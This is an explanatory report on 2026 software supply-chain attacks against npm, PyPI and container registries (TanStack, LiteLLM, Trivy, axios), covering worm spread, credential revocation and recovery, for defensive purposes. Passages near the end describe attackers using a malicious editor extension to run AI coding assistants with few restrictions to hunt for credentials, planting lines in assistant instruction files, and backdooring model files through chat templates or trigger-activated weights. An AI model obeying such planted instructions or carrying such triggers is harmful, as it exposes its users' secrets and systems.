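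The attacker invented an author name for the malicious code and gave the proposal an ordinary title, but the attack didn't require a maintainer to believe either. One of the project's other automatic checks needed a maintainer's approval before it could run a first-time contributor's code. Nobody gave that approval, so the check never ran. The risky setting let the job the attacker exploited run without the same approval. The attack on TanStack therefore exploited a configuration fault, with some deception to make the activity look normal.

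Seven people had publishing rights to TanStack's packages on npm. Passkeys on all seven accounts would not have stopped the attack, because the attack used none of those accounts. npm correctly recognised the release job, and the malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations. But the identity token identified only the job, so npm could not distinguish the project's own release step from other code running in the same job.

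This also limits how much LiteLLM's planned move to trusted publishing would help. It would eliminate the long-lived PyPI token that the attackers probably stole, but malicious code inside the release job could still request a new token. LiteLLM's plan to run tests, scans and releases in separate environments addresses that problem, provided the environments don't exchange files through a shared cache.

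TanStack was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests. The malicious code had its own way to publish, but the failed tests stopped the normal publishing step and made the attack easier to notice. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer. Outside researchers raised the alarm. TanStack says detection took about 20 minutes, but its own timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, closer to half an hour after the first packages appeared.

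Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm normally prevents maintainers from deleting a package that others depend on, so that software doesn't suddenly break. For most of the malicious versions, TanStack could only mark them as unsafe and ask npm to remove them, so people could still install them for hours longer. The team also emptied its caches, rebuilt the faulty job and pinned its outside build tools to exact revisions.

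The attack reached companies that used the packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes one case, in which intruders got into the company's GitHub environment. Grafana Labs found no unauthorized access to its customers' production systems.

### How a worm makes each victim a publisher

The TanStack malware was also a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself without an attacker directing each step. Once it ran on a maintainer's computer or a build runner, it searched for publishing credentials and other packages the victim maintained. It then published new versions of those packages containing the same malicious code.

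The first well-known worm of this kind on npm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. TeamPCP later called its own worm Mini Shai-Hulud, and many people concluded that the same group had written both. ramimac.me treats them as separate operations. The security company Socket dates the start of Mini Shai-Hulud to 29 April 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). An attack on npm packages related to the software company SAP came shortly before the one on TanStack.

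Sygnia found that attackers usually start these worms by phishing a maintainer or exploiting a weakness in a release process. The first credential may therefore come from deception, but the worm can then spread without it. When the next maintainer installs an update from the genuine page of a library they already use, the malicious code runs.

By 12 May, the wave that included TanStack had reached at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI, according to two security companies' counts reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). TanStack accounted for only a quarter of those packages. Another 65 belonged to UiPath, which makes office automation software.

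The wave also reached Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models. The company's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) links the incident to an affected developer's device and reports no effect on its wider infrastructure. The worm published malicious versions of three npm packages and one PyPI package that developers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The npm versions and the PyPI version were each online for roughly three hours.

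The npm versions failed because they tried to run a missing file. The PyPI version worked on Linux. It ran when a program loaded the library rather than during installation, so a developer who had turned off install scripts would still have been exposed.

Mistral's PyPI project normally used trusted publishing, but GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the malicious upload bypassed that process. No matching version existed in the project's source code. Presumably another credential could still publish packages, much as axios kept an old npm token after partly moving to trusted publishing.

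Guardrails AI, whose library helps developers check language model output, had a similar incident on 11 May. Security researchers identified the malicious version, 0.10.1, within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it, according to CraftedSignal's *Malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 Package Published to PyPI* (2026). OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the compromise to the same worm and warns that the code tries to spread to every package it can access.

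These libraries attract attackers interested in AI companies because developers often install them where they also keep keys for language models and private data. But the worm spread through whatever publishing rights it found, and developers in many fields used TanStack's packages, so it could reach these libraries without a list of AI companies.

A company can also reinfect itself. Sygnia worked with victims that had published poisoned packages to their customers and used the same packages internally. When these companies rebuilt an infected computer and installed their normal software, they risked bringing the worm back. They had to clean their release process and their internal copies of the packages as well as the computer.

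New variants kept appearing after the TanStack attack. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop reached more than 1,300 npm packages through compromised GitHub accounts, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In October, another variant infected the Tensorlake package and searched for cloud credentials and configuration files for Anthropic's Claude (Cross, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*).

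### When a worm grows and when it dies out

A simple calculation, similar to one that epidemiologists use for diseases, shows why some infections spread through hundreds of packages while others stop quickly:

*R* = *k* × *p*

Here *k* is the average number of new packages that the worm poisons after infecting one maintainer, and *p* is the chance that any one of those packages infects another maintainer before the registry removes it. Infecting a maintainer means running on a machine where the worm can find publishing credentials, so an ordinary user who installs the package doesn't count. Their product, *R* = *kp*, is the average number of new maintainers that each infected maintainer infects.

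Suppose each infected maintainer leads to ten poisoned packages, and each package has a 5% chance of infecting another maintainer. Then *R* is 0.5. An outbreak that starts with 100 maintainers will infect about 50 more, then 25, and eventually die out. If the chance rises to 20%, *R* becomes 2. A single infected maintainer then leads to 2 more, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63 after five rounds.

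The worm keeps growing only while *R* is greater than 1, so *p* has to stay below 1/*k* for it to die out. The May wave gives some idea of how much *k* can vary:

| Project | Packages poisoned (*k*) | The worm shrinks if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | 1 | 100% |
| Mistral AI | 4 | 25% |
| TanStack | 42 | 2.4% |
| UiPath | 65 | 1.5% |

The table counts each project as one victim, which fits TanStack well but may not fit UiPath, where several people's credentials could have been involved. The table also doesn't account for package popularity. One TanStack package, react-router, had about 12.7 million weekly downloads, so it was far more likely than an obscure package to reach another maintainer.

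Limiting each credential to one package lowers *k* most directly, because a worm that steals the credential can poison only that package instead of all the victim's packages. Requiring a second person to approve each release also helps, as long as the worm can't approve it from the same account or runner. Short-lived tokens leave less time to publish, but the TanStack attack shows how little time an automated attack needs.

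Several controls lower *p* by interrupting different steps in the spread from one maintainer to the next. A lock file or release cooldown can keep a maintainer from installing the new version before researchers find it. Turning off install scripts blocks one route, though not the one that the Mistral package on PyPI used. Publishing from a separate machine or an isolated runner keeps the worm from reaching the credentials.

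These measures can stop a worm even if many people don't use them. If a share *s* of maintainers is fully protected by a cooldown, and they are otherwise like everyone else, the calculation becomes:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = *R* × (1 − *s*)

Protecting just over half of maintainers makes the worm shrink when *R* is 2, but it takes more than 80% when *R* is 5. The maintainers of heavily used packages matter more than the average *R* suggests, because infecting one of them can start many new infections. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a cooldown of at least 24 hours, which would have been long enough for both the TanStack and Guardrails AI attacks to be detected.

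Lowering both factors reduces *R* more than lowering either one alone. With 42 packages and a 5% chance for each, *R* is 2.1. If narrower publishing rights cut the number of packages to 10 and faster detection cuts the chance to 2%, *R* falls to 0.2. These percentages are illustrative, and a real worm would also slow down as it reached maintainers it had already infected.

Attacks have continued since npm turned install scripts off by default. ChainDrop spread the following month, and the Tensorlake attack came in October. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, says these worms still start from an install script. They can probably still infect enough maintainers who run older versions of npm or have turned scripts back on to keep spreading.

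## Attacks through container registries

A container image arrives with everything already installed, whereas a poisoned package runs only after someone installs it. A company may run one image on hundreds of servers, and new servers often download it automatically when demand rises. Someone who controls what the registry delivers can therefore put code on all those servers without any employee choosing to install it.

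### Layers, tags and digests

A developer builds an image as a stack of layers. The bottom layers come from the base image, and each build step that adds, changes or deletes files puts another layer on top. The application that answers questions about company documents might have a small Linux system at the bottom, then Python, then the downloaded libraries, and finally the developer's own few hundred lines of code.

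A finished container image holds its own copies of its components. If a developer rebuilds the image while a registry is serving a poisoned component, the new image will still contain that component after the registry removes the original.

A new layer in a container image can hide a file in the layers below but can't remove it. Suppose one build step copies in a settings file containing a password and a later step deletes the file. The running program can no longer read the file, but anyone who downloads the image can extract it from the earlier layer. Publishing a corrected image doesn't help if someone has already copied the old one, so the owner has to replace the password.

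The digest of an image depends on every layer. The build software calculates a fingerprint for each layer, lists these fingerprints with the image's settings, and then calculates a fingerprint of the list:

digest = *H*(*H*(layer 1), *H*(layer 2), …, *H*(layer *n*), settings)

The function *H* turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing one byte in any layer changes that layer's fingerprint, which changes the list and therefore the digest. A machine that requests an image by digest can repeat the calculation and reject anything that doesn't match. To replace an existing image without changing its digest, an attacker would need about 2<sup>256</sup> guesses, far more than any computer could make.

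A tag has no such link to the contents, so anyone with publishing rights can usually move it to a different image. Suppose a company's servers run an image called assistant, and an attacker moves its "stable" tag on Tuesday morning:

| Server | Starts | Requests | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | assistant, tag "stable" | The original image |
| 2 | Tuesday | assistant, tag "stable" | The attacker's image |
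| 3 | Tuesday | assistant, by Monday's digest | The original image |

An administrator who compares the settings of Servers 1 and 2 will find no difference. The publisher could also have given Server 2 different software by moving the tag for an ordinary update, so a changed image doesn't raise suspicion.

A digest identifies files, but it doesn't show where they came from or whether they are safe. After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM audited its older images and matched two of them, tagged 1.82.3 and 1.82.3-stable, to the same revision of its source code, although their digests were different. Legitimate builds from the same source can differ, so an unfamiliar digest isn't proof that someone has tampered with the image.

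### The poisoned Trivy images

TeamPCP also distributed its malicious Trivy release of March 2026 through container registries. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* mentions Docker registries in general, and SiliconANGLE (2026) names Docker Hub and Amazon's container registry, ECR. Trend Micro counted five platforms in the wider campaign, including Docker Hub.

Many pipelines run a scanner as a container image to avoid installing it. A project that pinned Trivy's GitHub build step to an exact revision could still have received the malicious scanner if it fetched the scanner's image by a movable tag. Projects had to pin the version separately for each distribution route they used, and the attackers could publish through several routes with only one account.

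### How attackers took over LiteLLM's releases in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, unidentified attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, on PyPI, Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. The attackers in March had bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, but this time the pipeline built and published the malicious version.

The attack began with a leaked key and not with deception. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's final account, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds exact times:

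1. **LiteLLM exposed a key.** On 27 May, someone at the company published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company quickly removed the file and recognised that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked the master key.
2. **The attackers took an owner's token.** On 10 October, 136 days later, they used the key to enter the system. It held a GitHub command-line token so that the agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights.
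3. **They collected more tokens.** That evening they ran build jobs that sent them the secrets available to LiteLLM's pipelines. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attackers deleted the records of the jobs within minutes.
4. **They redirected the pipeline.** On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, they changed the release process to take its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".
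5. **They released the malicious version.** They started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

Agents that only propose changes don't need an owner's rights. If LiteLLM had given them a separate account limited to that task, the leaked key would have been much less useful to the attackers.

Two-factor login did not stop the attackers, because GitHub treats a command-line token as proof that the user has already passed the check. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when they use these tokens.

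Some early reports explain the theft differently. In *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, Markovic (2026) reported LiteLLM's first theory, that the attackers had entered an internal system through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Jensen and Wang's account, published a day later, replaced that theory.

### Two approvals from the same attackers

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attackers had two engineers' tokens, so they satisfied the relaxed rule by themselves.

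A rule that requires two people can ensure only that two accounts took part. These attackers had stolen several people's tokens from the shared build system, whereas the axios attackers controlled one maintainer's accounts.

The office device would have been a stronger obstacle but might not have prevented the release. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. They believe the attackers used the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left more conspicuous records.

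One control did block the attackers at first. They tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal, but LiteLLM restricted who could approve such changes, and the proposal wasn't approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Switching them off was easier to notice, but the first malicious package appeared about half an hour after they finished, at 4:40 a.m. in California.

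LiteLLM had strengthened its defences after March. Dholakia and Jaff describe removing about 6,000 open code branches to reduce the risk of attacks through them, but in October the attackers could create new ones. The company had also separated testing from releases, adopted trusted publishing and begun signing its images. Along with these changes, it announced immutable release tags on Docker Hub, which nobody can move after publication.

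Immutable tags would have stopped an attacker from replacing the contents of an old version, such as 1.106.2. But the attackers released a new version with a new tag, and moved general tags such as "latest", which have to stay movable so they can point to new releases.

### How long the malicious versions were available

Park's (2026) Korean summary of the incident, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, gives separate times for each registry. The affected tags on both container registries were "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable".

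| Registry | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39–13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46–13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46–14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, about 20 minutes after the images appeared. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and took about another 80 minutes to clean up Docker Hub, partly because it had to wake the people who had access. An emergency contact who was awake and could remove images might have saved two hours on Docker Hub, while better malware detection would have saved at most 20 minutes.

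Anyone who inspected the project's source code on GitHub during the attack would have found nothing malicious. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the release didn't match the public code labelled 1.107.0. GitHub, PyPI and Docker Hub all showed the same version number, but nothing ensured that they contained the same software.

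### What the malicious images did

Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that relays all their programs' requests to language models. The gateway stores the keys for every model provider the company uses, so one infected server can expose all of them. The malware copied those keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials and other secrets. It sent them to litellm.dev, a lookalike address that the attackers had registered on 13 October, three days after taking the first token. It also installed a backdoor that checked every hour for new instructions.

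Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. This made cleanup harder on ordinary computers because Python's package installer is itself a Python program, so using it to install a clean version would have run the malware again. Park therefore advises users to delete the malicious files first.

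Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the first upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package. The figure comes from PyPI statistics, so it excludes pulls of the container images. It includes downloads by mirrors and build systems, and Park warns against treating it as the number of infected machines.

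### Why the official image escaped in March

In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because its build pinned library versions and so did not install the poisoned PyPI packages. In October, the attackers controlled the pipeline that built the image, so pinning libraries could not protect it. Users were safe only if they had pinned the image version.

| How a user obtained LiteLLM during the attack | March 2026 | October 2026 |
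|---|---|---|
| From PyPI, without naming a version | Could receive malware | Could receive malware |
| In an image they built from the latest PyPI release | Could receive malware | Could receive malware |
| As the official image, by the tag "latest" | Clean | Malicious |
| As the official image, by the digest of an earlier release | Clean | Clean |

The October attack also did not affect LiteLLM's private registry for enterprise customers. Six days later, LiteLLM (2026) announced that it would use a private registry to deliver fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. It argued that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users without access to the private registry have to wait for the public release to be protected.

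### Copies that remain after removal

Removing an image from a public registry doesn't remove it from machines that have already downloaded it. A server that started the malicious LiteLLM image at noon could still have been running it that evening, hours after Docker Hub's tags were clean. Some systems also store a copy and reuse it at the next start without checking whether the registry's tag now points to a different image.

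Companies often keep a mirror of a public registry to speed up downloads or guard against outages. A mirror that copied a malicious image during an attack can continue to deliver it inside the company. The malicious Trivy images could have remained available this way.

To find these copies, a company needs to know which digests its servers ran. A record that a server started "latest" on 21 October is little help, because that tag pointed to clean software in the morning, malicious software at noon and clean software again by mid-afternoon. A company that recorded the digest can compare it with the digest of the malicious image, which Park's summary gives. A company that downloads by tag can still log the digest each time.

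### Registries inside AI hosting services

AI hosting services often build container images for their customers and store them in an internal registry. If one customer's program can write to that registry, an attacker can change other customers' images without stealing a publisher's token. In 2024, researchers at Wiz showed that this was possible on Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small AI applications. Code they ran while building an application could overwrite the images in an internal registry. Hugging Face fixed the fault.

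Customers are unlikely to notice such a change. They may never see the internal registry, and the hosting service usually decides whether its servers request images by tag or by digest. The service can prevent the attack by giving each build access only to its own images.

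## How attackers keep access to accounts, machines and build systems

A malicious release usually disappears within hours, but the people who published it may still be inside. They may hold the account they used, have malware on a maintainer's computer or have changed the pipeline that builds the next version. Each of these needs its own remedy:

| What the attackers leave behind | What removes it | What leaves it in place |
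|---|---|---|
| A changed email address on an account | Restoring the old address, with the registry's help if necessary | Requesting a password reset, which goes to the new address |
| Stolen or extra access tokens | Revoking every token | Changing the password |
| An added owner | Removing every owner whom the project can't confirm | Recovering the hijacked account |
| A trojan or background service | Wiping the computer | Uninstalling the package that delivered it |
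| A file that runs whenever Python starts | Deleting the file, then rebuilding the computer | Installing a clean version over the malicious one |
| Altered build instructions or tags | Restoring them from a trusted revision | Replacing the project's tokens |
| A rogue runner | Disconnecting every unknown runner | Erasing the project's own runners |
| A malicious editor extension or changed assistant settings | Removing the extension and restoring the settings from a trusted copy | Updating the AI assistant |

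### Hijacked accounts

The attackers who took over Jason Saayman's npm account replaced its email address with their own. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, traced the change through npm's public records, which include a copy of the maintainer list for each release. Saayman's listed address changed to an attacker's between axios 1.14.0 and the malicious 1.14.1.

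Websites usually send password reset links to the email address on file. If an attacker has changed that address, a maintainer who requests a reset may send the link to the attacker, so the maintainer needs to correct the address first.

The same records listed the other axios maintainers unchanged, so the attackers had not added an owner by the time they published 1.14.1. Responders still need to check for added owners, who would keep their rights after the maintainer recovered the hijacked account. When npm deleted the malicious version, its detailed record also disappeared from public view, so investigators should save a version's record as soon as they suspect a hijack.

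Access tokens often keep working after a password change. In October 2026 LiteLLM's attackers held GitHub tokens belonging to three people, so securing one person's account would have left them with the other two people's tokens. Jensen and Wang describe a more drastic response. As soon as the company suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every account from its organisation except one that it was confident the attackers had not touched, which it temporarily made an owner. It also set out to revoke all tokens for internal systems and outside services, whether or not it had evidence that they had been stolen.

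A GitHub token gives no more access than its owner has, so removing the members made their stolen tokens useless against LiteLLM's private projects even before anyone revoked the tokens. It would also have removed any account the attackers had added. But the removal also cut off nearly all of LiteLLM's own engineers during an emergency.

Nobody at axios could do this. The first maintainer to respond, known as DigitalBrainJS, had fewer rights than the hijacked account and had to ask npm to intervene. npm removed the malicious versions and revoked the tokens. Giving a second maintainer equal rights would have helped, but it would also have created a second account worth hijacking, and an attacker who moved first could have used either account to remove the other. Small projects may do better to find out in advance how to reach the registry's security staff.

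### Deleted and buried warnings

An attacker with a maintainer's GitHub account can also control what visitors to the project's page read. Ashish Kurmi, a co-founder of the security company StepSecurity, posted a warning on the axios page while the malicious versions were still available, and the attackers deleted it. *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026), an account by a colleague of Kurmi's, reports that he reposted the warning and the attackers deleted it about 20 times, until GitHub suspended the hijacked account. The next thread stayed up and drew more than 800 comments.

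During the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a researcher reported the malicious start-up file on GitHub at 11:48 UTC. Sixty-one minutes later, someone using the account of LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, closed the report without comment. BoostSecurity attributes the closure to the attackers because nine minutes later someone began using the same account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public.

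Bots then flooded the thread. Of its 334 comments, 293 repeated one of eight phrases, such as "Thanks for the tip!" The comments came from 123 accounts, 42% of which were at least six years old. Many had real names and projects of their own, so removing new or empty accounts would not have stopped the spam. For the same reason, BoostSecurity suspects that the attackers had stolen real developers' login sessions.

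At least 89 of the 123 accounts had also posted in a thread about Trivy a few days earlier. According to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), the attackers had used a hijacked service account there to delete the discussion of the February theft. When people started a new discussion, 47 bot accounts posted in it within 12 seconds.

The delay probably did more harm at axios than at LiteLLM, because anyone who missed the axios warning could still have installed the trojan. According to LiteLLM's timeline, PyPI had quarantined the LiteLLM packages about half an hour before the first report appeared, so closing that report exposed few new users. It could still have delayed people who had already installed the malware from replacing their keys.

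Anyone who can moderate a project's page can remove a warning posted there. StepSecurity also published a warning on its own site, reported the packages to npm and told GitHub that someone was abusing the account. The attacker could not use the hijacked account to delete any of those messages.

### Malware that outlives the package

The trojan in the malicious axios versions worked differently on each operating system, and Tafani-Dereeper found that only the Windows version had a way to persist. It created a start-up entry, disguised as a Microsoft update, that downloaded the malware again at every login. A programming mistake prevented the trojan from starting on the first run, but the attackers could have delivered a repaired version at the next login. A Windows user who found no trojan running might therefore still have been at risk.

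The Mac and Linux versions had no such entry, although the attackers could have sent a command to add one. In containers and on build runners, the Linux version crashed soon after sending out a list of the files in several folders.

The install script also removed the evidence. After fetching the trojan, it deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, published by the United Nations University, warns that neither reading the folder nor running npm's audit command would reveal the infection. The weight of such an inspection follows from a standard rule of probability:

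odds of infection afterwards = odds before × *P*(nothing found | infected) / *P*(nothing found | not infected)

If the cleanup always removes the malicious script, an inspector will find no trace of the script whether or not the computer is infected, so finding nothing does not change the odds of infection. A company that thought a laptop had a 20% chance of being infected should still think so after an inspector finds nothing in the package.

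A folder called plain-crypto-js is a sign that the malicious version of axios was installed, because the genuine axios never used that package. A missing folder does not rule out an infection, because a developer may have deleted the project's libraries and reinstalled them. Sharma reports that many developers asked whether doing this was enough. It was not, because it removes the folder but leaves the trojan, which is elsewhere on the computer. Installation logs and network records that show contact with the attackers' server are better evidence.

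Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file so that any Python program could set off the malware, as in the October release. Coopersmith (2026) passed on this warning the same day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*.

Uninstalling the package is a poor remedy. Starting Python's package installer can set off the malware again. The installer also normally deletes only the files that came with the package, so it could leave behind a backdoor. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, relays an advisory that the malicious code installed one. Cleaning the computer also can't recover keys that the malware has already sent out. LiteLLM told users to delete the start-up file, search the computer for further signs of intrusion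 and replace every secret that had been on it.

The malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4, installed a background service on developers' computers. The service regularly checked a server for another program to run. According to Aqua Security, the server offered only a link to a joke music video on 20 March, but by 22 March it was delivering new malware. A developer who deleted the scanner on 20 March but missed the service could still have been infected on 22 March. The scanner did not install the service on GitHub's build runners, perhaps because GitHub erases them after each job, which would also remove the service.

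Running the scanner in a container did not always protect the machine either. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) points out that some common setups let the scanner control the software that runs all the machine's containers, which amounts to control of the machine. Users with such a setup should treat the whole machine as compromised.

### Altered build systems and developer tools

Erasing a runner removes any malware on it, but the next runner follows the same instructions. These instructions, which GitHub calls workflows, are stored as files in the project's repository. An attacker who has changed one of these files can collect fresh secrets every time the job runs.

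During the March attack on Trivy, the attackers used the hijacked service account to send malicious workflows to three of Aqua Security's repositories, seeking more of the project's credentials, including signing keys and logins for Docker Hub and Slack. Aqua Security describes these as attempted thefts and has not confirmed that they succeeded, but Wiz's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that the workflows did send out secrets.

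If LiteLLM had replaced all its tokens in October but left its release process pointing at the lookalike repository, its next genuine release would have contained the attackers' code again. The attackers had also put their secret-stealing workflows in side branches of internal repositories, where someone reviewing only the main branch would not have seen them.

Trivy's owners had trouble undoing the damage to their version tags. GitHub has an optional protection called immutable releases, which prevents anyone from changing a published version. After the attackers moved the tags of trivy-action to malicious code, GitHub treated the altered tags as immutable. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have turned on the protection deliberately. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the owners' advisory on GitHub, explains that they could delete the tags but not recreate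 them under the same names. They republished the old versions with a "v" in front of the names, and three were still missing when they last updated the advisory on 30 March. Projects whose pipelines used the old names had to change their settings before their builds would work again.

An attacker with administrative rights could also connect their own computer as a runner and receive the project's jobs, with any secrets those jobs carry. Replacing every token the jobs use would not end this rogue runner's access, because the build system would send it the new ones. Aqua Security and LiteLLM describe altered workflows rather than rogue runners, but an administrator can quickly check for rogue runners by comparing the list of connected runners with the machines the project owns.

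Attackers can also hide in code editors and AI coding assistants. ARMO, a cloud security company, reports that the February attack on Trivy included two malicious versions of an extension for the VS Code editor. The extension started AI coding assistants with few restrictions and had them look for credentials on the developer's computer. Using the assistants to search is different from making a lasting change to their settings.

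An attacker could do more harm with a lasting change to an assistant's instructions. Many assistants read instructions from a project file each time they start, and some can run commands without the user's approval. A line added to that file would take effect at every start, much like the Python start-up file, and would reach every colleague who downloaded the project. Reviewers should therefore treat changes to these files as changes to code.

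### Why Trivy's first clean-up failed

Trivy's owners replaced credentials after the theft in late February, but the attackers returned on 19 March. Proulx first reported that the owners had never replaced the main stolen token, then corrected this. Six scheduled jobs in a row had failed between 28 February and 1 March before working again, as they would if someone had cancelled the old token and later supplied a new one. By 20 March, the owners had still not replaced the key used to sign some of Trivy's packages since 2019.

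According to the advisory, the attackers probably regained access because the owners replaced credentials over a few days and did not revoke them all at once. An attacker with one working token could have used it to read the new secrets. Aqua Security says that some old credentials stayed valid, which is consistent with the advisory's explanation because a credential the owners missed could have been that token. Neither account identifies exactly which credential the attackers used.

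An example with three credentials shows how this happens. Suppose an attacker has stolen all of a small company's credentials:

- The pipeline token can change build jobs, and so can read every secret stored in the build system. Those secrets include the vault key and the publishing token.
- The vault key opens the company's password store, which contains the pipeline token and the publishing token.
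- The publishing token can only publish releases.

The company replaces one credential a day:

| Day | The company replaces | The attacker reads the replacement with | What the attacker holds that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Publishing token | Old pipeline token | Old pipeline token, old vault key, new publishing token |
| Tuesday | Pipeline token | Old vault key | New pipeline token, old vault key, new publishing token |
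| Wednesday | Vault key | New pipeline token | New pipeline token, new vault key, new publishing token |

By Wednesday evening the company has replaced every credential, but the attacker has copies of all the new ones. Replacing them in a different order would not have helped, because the pipeline token and the vault key can each be used to get the other. Whichever one the company replaces last, the attacker already has the new version of the other and can use it to get the replacement. The company could shut the attacker out by replacing both before the attacker copies the first replacement, but a program that watches for new secrets can copy it within seconds.

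Now suppose the company revokes all three on Monday morning before it creates any replacement. The attacker then has no working credential with which to steal the new ones, so the company can safely wait until Wednesday to issue them. Docker's general rule is to revoke all credentials simultaneously and only then issue new ones.

The rule works only if the list of credentials is complete. If the attacker also holds a forgotten fourth credential that can open the password store, Monday's work is wasted. Listing a credential also doesn't help if no one revokes it, as happened with LiteLLM's master key, which the company meant to revoke in May 2026.

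Revoking all credentials first also stops the work that depends on them. At least 33 of Aqua Security's workflows used Trivy's main token, and replacing that one token interrupted a scheduled job for about a day and a half. It is understandable for a team to replace credentials gradually to keep its builds running, but this may also let the attacker keep access.

Aqua Security's second clean-up was also incomplete. On 22 March, three days after the company thought it had contained the attack, someone published two more malicious scanner images on Docker Hub, where they stayed for about ten hours. According to GitHub's advisory, the attackers used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials and did not need GitHub. They may have stolen these credentials on 19 March, since Proulx found that the poisoned release job had access to the project's Docker Hub login. If so, the attack itself had added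 to the credentials that Aqua needed to revoke.

### The order of recovery

Responders to these incidents did not all follow one written plan. Their actions and advice fit together in this order:

1. Isolate whatever the attackers may control. Disconnect infected computers, stop the pipelines and block new releases. LiteLLM locked its public registries in October. The Apache Software Foundation disabled a whole class of outside build steps during the Trivy attack, knowing that some projects' builds would fail. Investigators should save logs and suspicious files at this point, before anyone deletes them.
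2. Revoke every credential that an affected computer or pipeline could read, along with open login sessions. Do this from a computer that was never exposed, and do not wait for proof of theft.
3. Rebuild computers from scratch and restore workflows, tags and settings from a trusted revision. Remove unknown owners and runners.
4. Reissue credentials, only to rebuilt systems, and give each one fewer rights where possible.
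5. Check everything published since the attackers first got in.

The middle steps are easy to do in the wrong order. If a team issues new credentials before rebuilding its machines, a trojan still on one of them may steal the credentials. If it rebuilds a pipeline before revoking the old tokens, the attackers can use those tokens to alter the pipeline again. The team should warn users without waiting for any of these steps, because users have their own keys to replace.

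The last step can take days. After the March attack, LiteLLM audited its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on PyPI and its container registry. For each one, it downloaded the published file, calculated its fingerprint, searched it for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the source code. Dholakia and Jaff add that the security company Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions. LiteLLM published nothing new until 30 March, six days after the attack.

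Such a check has to continue after the first clean-up. Docker found that at 03:26 UTC on 20 March, hours after Aqua Security had removed the malicious image of its Trivy scanner, the attackers pointed the image's "latest" tag at malicious content again. Docker warns everyone who used that tag between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. Aqua's advisory lists only two shorter periods for the images, about three hours on 19 March and ten hours from 22 March. A company that checked only its records from those periods could miss a malicious image it had downloaded on 20 or 21 March.

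## How a tampered model carries the attack with it

Someone with write access to a model's repository can change the weights and the other files stored there. These usually include small files that prepare the text going into and out of the model, and sometimes scripts that run while a program loads it. Companies copy models, train them further on their own data and publish the results, so a change can remain in those versions after the registry repairs the original.

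| What the attacker changes | When the change takes effect | What happens if a developer trains the model further |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in a pickle file | Each time a program loads the file | Saving the new weights normally leaves the commands behind, but the developer's computer may already be infected. |
| A bundled script | Each time a program loads the model with scripts allowed | The script usually stays, because the new version needs one too. |
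| The tokenizer, which converts between text and numbers | Whenever the model uses an altered entry | The altered file carries over. |
| The chat template, which arranges a conversation for the model | At every prompt, or only at prompts with a chosen phrase | The template carries over unless the developer replaces it. |
| The weights | Only when a chosen trigger appears | The change may weaken or survive. |

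### Code that runs on loading

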